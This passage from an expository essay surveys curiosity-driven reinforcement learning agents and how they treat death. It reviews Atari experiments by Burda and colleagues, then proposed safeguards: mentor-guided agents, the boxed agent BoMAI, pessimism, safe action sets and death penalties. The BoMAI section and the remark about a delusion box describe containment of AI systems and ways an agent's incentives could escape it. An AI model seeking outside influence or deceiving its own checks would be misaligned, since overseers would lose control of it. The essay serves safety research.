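Much larger experiments come from deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without any external reward. An agent's only reward was its error in predicting a simplified description of what it would see next. Because this error measures surprise, the agents resemble Shannon-KSA more than KL-KSA.

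The researchers also removed the signal that tells an agent a game has ended, because it can shape behaviour even without curiosity. An agent that earns one point for each step it stays alive will play Breakout well to keep the game going. If the rewards are negative, it will try to end the game as quickly as possible, just as AIXI prefers death when all rewards are negative. Without the signal, losing the last life is an ordinary step that leads to the opening screen, and the agent has reason to avoid that step "only if it is boring".

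Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying, and they attribute this to boredom. When a game ends, the agent returns to the start, which it has seen most often and can predict best. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, so a curious agent tries to keep the ball in play.

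The published measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. Agents using the better of two leading methods scored higher than a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. Survival usually raises a player's score, but scores don't measure how often the agents died. A more direct test would send the agent somewhere new after each death. If boredom is the reason for its caution, the agent should then start to seek death.

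Later the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried a different measure of novelty. They used the screens the agent had seen to train one neural network to imitate another, whose random settings never changed. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as a reward for finding something new. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, which removes one of the main reasons agents chase noise.

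They used this method to test how ending the reward at death affects exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of deadly obstacles with 24 rooms on its first level. Some agents were trained to maximize curiosity reward only until game over, while others were trained to maximize it across successive games. Among agents that received only curiosity reward, those trained across games found more rooms, and one run reached 21. The difference was smaller when agents were also rewarded for the game's score.

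The researchers had predicted this result, using the example of a player, Alice, who attempts a difficult jump toward what may be a secret room. If game over cuts her future reward to zero, she may become "overly risk averse", even though after dying she would only have to do the dull work of playing back to the same place. The experiment supports the claim that treating death as the end reduces exploration. But it measured rooms and scores, not how often agents accepted a risk, so the explanation that they explored less because they were more cautious remains an interpretation.

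The agents were also drawn to danger, although nobody had designed them to be. Once they had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often kept playing around dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another game. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and stay in, so an agent sees them less often than safe ones and they remain novel to it. In one episode, the researchers linked four peaks in the novelty reward to losing a life and eight to narrowly escaping an enemy.

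The agents' tendency to stay near the skull is some of the most suggestive evidence that curiosity can draw an agent toward danger, but it was observed without a controlled comparison. In the main runs, the agents' curiosity reward continued after game over, so they had little to lose by staying there. An agent that valued information gain would have less reason to stay than these agents did, because it would lose interest once it could predict the skull's movements.

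Noise caused problems in these experiments too. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. The television drastically slowed the agent in learning to reach a rewarded goal, although with enough training the agent sometimes still succeeded. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent that sought prediction errors could not predict which room it would be in next when it stood near a doorway. It kept moving back and forth between the two rooms and finished with an average score of 400, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation.

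Later researchers have moved closer to KL-KSA's solution. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes recent methods that reward an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. These methods address the agent's attraction to noise, but it would still be attracted to a dangerous test with an informative result.

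### Why a restart is not a death

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) distinguishes an ordinary reset, after which the agent starts again, from a terminal state, which allows no continuation and no rescue by an outside reset. Most game experiments lack this distinction. By this definition, a trap on Cohen and colleagues' grid is terminal, but game over in an Atari game is not.

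The difference changes the cost of dying. For the door in the earlier example, a permanent trap costs the agent an expected $\gamma pR$ bits, where $p$ is the probability of the trap and $R$ is the discounted information still available elsewhere. Suppose that the trap instead sends the agent back after $T$ dull steps, with its memory intact. The expected cost is then only

$$\gamma p\,(1-\gamma^{T})\,R$$

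If $T$ is 100, the agent loses 63 per cent of $R$ at a discount factor of 0.99, but less than 10 per cent at 0.999. A more patient agent therefore loses less of $R$ to a restart, but patience does not reduce the share lost to a permanent trap.

Whether a trap is permanent can greatly affect a knowledge-seeking agent's choices. At even odds and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent facing a permanent trap opens the door before collecting a safe fact only if the fact is worth less than 0.02 bits. If the trap holds the agent for just ten uninformative steps, the threshold rises to 0.17 bits. An experimenter who watched the agent with the temporary trap would conclude that it was reckless, although the same agent would be far more careful if the trap were permanent.

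Restarts also let agents learn from their own deaths. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of a game at once, all training the same network, so a fatal jump in one copy could improve play in the others. After enough deaths, the network can learn to avoid a skull. An agent with one life can't learn this way. It has to judge whether an object is deadly before touching it, using only its prior and what it has seen from a safe distance, and a game that restarts doesn't test this ability.

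Even when failure is permanent, the experimenter still has to decide what a dead agent perceives. On Cohen and colleagues' grid, a trapped agent keeps receiving percepts, so the experiment doesn't cover deaths after which percepts stop. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* describes real death as the breakdown of the boundary between agent and world, which a simulation cannot represent if it fixes that boundary in advance.

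Some recent work on curiosity gives agents motives besides curiosity or puts them under external pressure. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) treats good exploration as a balance between pursuing the unknown and what the agent can control. A desire for control would give an agent a reason to avoid fatal states even after it had nothing left to learn, so its survival would not show that curiosity alone had kept it safe.

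*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes testing curious agents in an environment with limited resources, where habits that would otherwise be stable become unsustainable. For example, an agent that spent all its time watching noise might run out of what it needs to continue. The experiment is meant to show whether this pressure can correct the known failures of curiosity. It would also test caution about death, but only if running out ended the agent's life permanently. If the environment refilled the agent's supplies and let it carry on, the agent would again face only a delay.

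## What would make an information-seeking agent explore safely?

A knowledge-seeker that plans perfectly will still enter a fatal state once it has nothing better to learn, so better planning alone cannot make it safe. Researchers have proposed having someone else explore, making the agent plan for the worst case, and confining it to actions already known to be safe. A designer could also penalize death or teach the agent about dangers in advance. Most of these remedies keep the agent from learning something it would otherwise have found out.

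### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues call the mentored agent from their grid of traps Mentee. It maximizes expected reward as AIXI does, except that at each step it may let a mentor choose the action. It holds beliefs about the mentor's policy as well as about the environment, and its prior over both has finite entropy. It decides whether to defer by estimating how much it would learn. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information that, $k$ steps ago, Mentee expected to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring. At step $t$ it defers with probability

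$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. The fractions keep the total from exceeding 1: one-step mentoring contributes at most 1/2, two-step mentoring at most 1/6, and so on. Past estimates stay in the sum so that a long and informative stretch of mentoring has a fair chance of running to its end.

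The strongly optimal agent Inq uses a similar rule, but it estimates what KL-KSA would learn, whereas Mentee estimates what it would learn from watching its mentor. If Mentee is sure that the mentor will never jump off the cliff, its uncertainty about what would happen after a jump gives it no reason to defer to the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems about Mentee, assuming that it has a bounded horizon and that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The first is that the probability of deferring goes to zero. If mentoring kept promising some fixed amount of information, Mentee would keep accepting it and would learn an infinite amount in total, which a finite-entropy prior rules out. The second is that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, whose policy is $\pi^h$:

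$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{\mathrm{Mentee}}_\mu-V^{\pi^h}_\mu\big)\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. If the mentor's policy would earn more than its own, Mentee would switch to it.

Because the second theorem compares Mentee with its mentor rather than the best possible policy, Mentee does not have to try everything. If the mentor never presses the red button, Mentee can also avoid it and still meet the standard, even in the copy of the world where the eighth press brings endless reward. Mentee may therefore never find out what the button does.

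Cohen and colleagues warn that "there is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". Mentee can still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. When it acts alone, it makes the same choices as AIXI would with the same beliefs, so it would walk through the earlier door for the reward behind it, despite a 40 per cent risk of a trap. The mentor must also be trustworthy. A mentor who can recognize every danger could veto bad actions, which Cohen and colleagues consider the better solution. But they believe mentors often avoid a disaster only because the steps leading to it are complicated and unfamiliar, and would not recognize those steps if an agent took them.

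Leaving all exploration to a mentor would change almost everything a pure knowledge-seeker does. Mentee can still work on earning reward when it isn't exploring, but a knowledge-seeker has no second task. It would only watch, and it could learn only what the mentor's behaviour revealed.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a simpler version of the same rule for an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. It operates in episodes, and opening the door ends the current one. Its only goal is to maximize reward within the current episode. Because it can't influence the outside world until that episode's rewards are settled, it gains nothing from power over that world.

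BoMAI has a human mentor do the exploring, one whole episode at a time. The probability of an exploratory episode is $\min\{1,\eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$, where IG is the information that BoMAI expects to gain from it. Exploration fades because the total expected gain is finite. The expected gain from an episode is at least the probability of exploring multiplied by IG. This product is roughly proportional to the square of that probability, so the sum of the squares must be finite too. For example, with $\eta=0.1$ and 20 bits of initial uncertainty, the squares add up to at most 2 on average over the worlds BoMAI considers possible. It can therefore expect fewer than 200 episodes in which its chance of calling the mentor exceeds 10 per cent. Like Mentee, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor.

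The box does more to protect people from BoMAI than to protect BoMAI from its own actions, and it protects people only if BoMAI learns that its rewards do not depend on the outside world. To make this more likely, Cohen and colleagues give BoMAI a prior that penalizes hypotheses for the memory they use within an episode. They assume that any hypothesis in which outside events influence the current rewards needs more memory than the true one. If so, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will probably eventually have no incentive to influence the outside world, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

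Short episodes would make a knowledge-seeker more dangerous if it did its own exploring, because it would have nothing to lose on the last step of each episode. BoMAI avoids this problem because it seeks reward and a human explores for it.

### How much help does the agent need?

The theorems about Mentee and BoMAI cover the agent's behavior in the distant future and do not bound its losses before then. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound for a much smaller class, with finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. The agent has an advisor who never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent acts for itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor would sometimes take the same action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable,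 so there is a small risk that it discards the true one.

In Kosoy's theorem, as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, its average loss falls to a tenth, and it needs ten times as many delegations. Unlike asymptotic optimality, the average loss counts everything the agent loses by entering a trap.

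A mentor does not help in every setting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent's average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero.

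Their main assumption, "local generalization", is that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably as the similarity decreases. Learning becomes very slow when states vary along many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the total loss over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. The assumption fails in the class of all computable environments, where the seventh and eighth presses of the red button may look identical but have completely different results.

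### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, changed how the agent acts when it doesn't defer. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

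AIXI enters the door at any risk below 50 per cent, but a pessimist with $\beta=0.95$ stays out until the risk falls below 5 per cent. Until then, "trap" is among its top hypotheses, so the worst case for entering is a reward of 0 forever.

The safety theorem uses the copying argument from the destruction theorem in reverse. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true world $\mu$ in which all rewards are 0 from the moment $E$ occurs. As with the earlier copies, no evidence can lower the agent's belief in $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$ before that moment. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy always stays among the top hypotheses. The worst case for causing $E$ is then 0, so the agent does something else or, if every option has a worst case of 0, asks its mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at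 least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $c_E$ is the copy's prior weight relative to that of the true world. The designers need not know how to define $E$. They only need a limit on how hard it is to compute whether $E$ has occurred.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a much stronger belief in the true world. Raising $w(\mu)$ to one half would lower the required $\beta$ to 0.999995.

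Such an agent has to give up asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent must keep pressing the red button because the button leads to heaven in one copy of its world. In another copy it leads to hell, so the pessimist leaves the button alone if it is untried. If the button really does lead to heaven, the pessimist falls permanently short of the best possible value. It can still outperform its mentor at familiar things. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

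But a discovery is often something that has never happened before, and the theorem applies to good and bad novelties alike. In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it begins to act and is less likely to surpass humans. He is unsure how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust.

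Pessimism would also work less well if the agent sought information instead of reward. Under a single hypothesis $\nu$, the expected information gain from a test is $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$. If the trap is visible and has a probability of 0.1, opening the door yields 3.3 bits if there is a trap and 0.15 bits if there isn't. A pessimistic knowledge-seeker with nothing else to learn opens the door, because even the worst case of 0.15 bits is more than it would gain by staying outside. If death is silent, the worst case is 0 bits, the same as for staying outside, and the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. Pessimism keeps an agent alive only if its utility function ranks death below a life in which it learns nothing.

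### Seeking information only where it is safe

A designer can restrict the agent's choices without changing its utility. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines a restriction on choices with curiosity. Its agent must learn the laws of motion of the physical system it controls, but it already knows a cost function that measures danger. It keeps a set of plausible models and counts a policy as safe if the expected cost stays below a limit under every model in the set. It then chooses the safe policy that leads through the states it is most uncertain about. This uncertainty is about the laws of motion and excludes noise, so the agent resembles KL-KSA more than Shannon-KSA.

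Learning enlarges the set of policies the agent knows to be safe. For example, a person walking on a frozen lake might need ice at least 5 centimetres thick and know that its thickness changes by at most 1 centimetre per metre. If the ice underfoot is 12 centimetres thick, the next 7 metres are safe in every direction. A new measurement at the edge of that circle may show that it is safe to go further. The walker can map all the ice that such steps can reach, but will never find thick ice that lies beyond a band too thin to cross.

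As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent stays within the cost limit in every episode. They also prove that after finitely many episodes it can find a policy close to the best one in the part of the safe set it can reach. Both results depend on several assumptions:

- The laws of motion and the costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.
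- The agent starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe.

In experiments with a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent committed no safety violations while learning, whereas a version without pessimism and an unrestricted explorer both broke the limits. The safe agent ended with a lower reward than either. For harder tasks with camera images, the researchers let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps before counting safety violations, which they compare to learning under supervision.

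*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also assumes a known safe starting set, and proves that an agent that begins there can explore the dynamics as far as safety permits, up to a chosen tolerance. One way to construct the starting set is to find a region around an equilibrium point where the system stays stable under every plausible model.

A universal agent can rely on neither smoothness nor a safe place to start. Its hypotheses include sudden changes like the one at the eighth press of the red button, and under some hypotheses even standing still is fatal at step 1,000. If it allowed only actions that were safe under every hypothesis, it could not act at all. If it ignored hypotheses below some weight, it could act, but would be safe only to the extent that those hypotheses were false. "Return to the current state" is also hard to define for such an agent,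 because its environment may depend on the whole history and no history repeats.

Within a suitable smaller class, a restriction has one advantage over the agent's own caution, because it rules out actions the agent considers too dangerous however much it could learn from them. Without a restriction, KL-KSA will run almost any risk for a large enough discovery.

### Putting a price on death

A penalty keeps the trade-off but changes the terms. Suppose a designer subtracts $D$ bits from KL-KSA's utility whenever it enters a trap. The following results are calculations from the definitions, not published theorems. If the agent has nothing else to learn and the trap is visible, it refuses to open the door when $pD>H(p)$, or

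$$D>\frac{H(p)}{p}$$

The right side is the information gained per unit of risk, which is 2 bits at even odds and grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. So no finite penalty makes the agent refuse every risky test, but each extra bit of penalty roughly halves the highest risk it will accept. The agent refuses any risk above about 0.27 per cent with a penalty of 10 bits, and any risk above about 2.6 in a million with a penalty of 20 bits.

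The penalty must be larger if the door might lead to further discoveries. With even odds, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 12-bit chart in the safe room, the penalty must exceed 12.8 bits. If the agent has at most $B$ bits left to learn, a penalty above $B/p$ bits is always enough for a door with risk $p$.

A penalty also makes the agent gather more evidence before taking a risk. Without one, the agent that had seen a trap through the unreliable window did better by opening the door at once. With a penalty of 2 bits, opening the door at its estimated risk of 90 per cent is worth $0.47-1.8=-1.33$ bits, so the agent keeps looking and opens the door only if later looks bring the estimated risk below one half.

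The agent could still take many small risks, but the finite supply of information limits their total. If it always has an option it regards as harmless, it never has to accept a plan with negative value. Over its lifetime, the penalties it expects then cannot exceed the information it expects to gain, which is at most the entropy of its prior. By its own initial estimate,

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever dies})\le\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{D}$$

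With 20 bits of initial uncertainty and a penalty of 2,000 bits, this bound is 1 per cent. For the true world the guarantee is again weaker by a factor of $1/w(\mu)$, so if that world has an initial weight of one in a thousand, the same 1 per cent requires a penalty of two million bits. A universal agent is never certain that an option is harmless, so the penalty can only steer it toward whichever option seems least dangerous. An infinite penalty would not help, because every policy would then have a value of minus infinity and the agent could not choose between them.

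An agent with this penalty no longer seeks only knowledge. It needs no teacher to reward it, but someone has to define death for it, which Cohen and colleagues deliberately avoided doing in their theorem. If the penalty depends on what the agent perceives, the agent could use a delusion box to hide the signs of a trap from itself, so it also loses some of the immunity to self-deception that Orseau valued.

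Penalizing irreversible changes in general would be even harder, because opening a sealed letter is irreversible, and so is reading it if the agent cannot forget. The designer would have to decide which changes matter, and for a universal agent there may be no list of states to search for them.

### Learning about a trap before meeting it

KL-KSA goes through a dangerous door only to learn something, so telling it what is behind the door gives it less reason to go through. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can perform, the necessary knowledge already exists, and the problem is getting it into the algorithm. Since much of that knowledge is hard to write down, having the algorithm learn it from a person may be easier than programming it in.

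Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a door leads to a trap, and a guardian who is right 999 times in 1,000 tells it that the door does. The agent's estimate rises to 99.9 per cent, and opening the door is now worth only 0.011 bits. With no penalty, the agent will still eventually open the door because the value is above zero, but a penalty of 0.012 bits would stop it. Good information about a trap thus makes even a tiny penalty effective. If the guardian wrongly says that the door is safe, the agent will open it, at what it believes is a one-in-a-thousand risk, unless the penalty exceeds 11.4 bits.

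Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of preparation to raising a child. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child grows up, its beliefs should be accurate enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may also need a theory of "parenting".

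Kosoy has informally sketched what the world would have to be like for this to work. It would have to allow a series of learners, each more powerful than the last. The first is too weak to fall into traps often, and it runs briefly enough to keep its total risk small. The second starts with everything the first has learned, which is enough to keep its own risk small, and so on. At a risk of one in a million per step, for example, the first learner could explore for 10,000 steps with about a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The risk would have to shrink from one learner to the next, because a hundred stages at 1 per cent each would leave a 37 per cent chance of survival.

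Our world has some features that make such a progression plausible. Physical laws seem to be the same everywhere, most effects of an action stay local, and small things often behave like large ones, so an engineer can learn from a model bridge how a real one might collapse. People have also learned enough to avoid a nuclear war without fighting one first. But the class of all computable environments also contains worlds without these features.

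Some traps give no warning, such as a pit behind one of two identical doors. Plaut and colleagues use a similar choice to show why no agent can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. Their own agent would have to ask a mentor who knew which option was safe.
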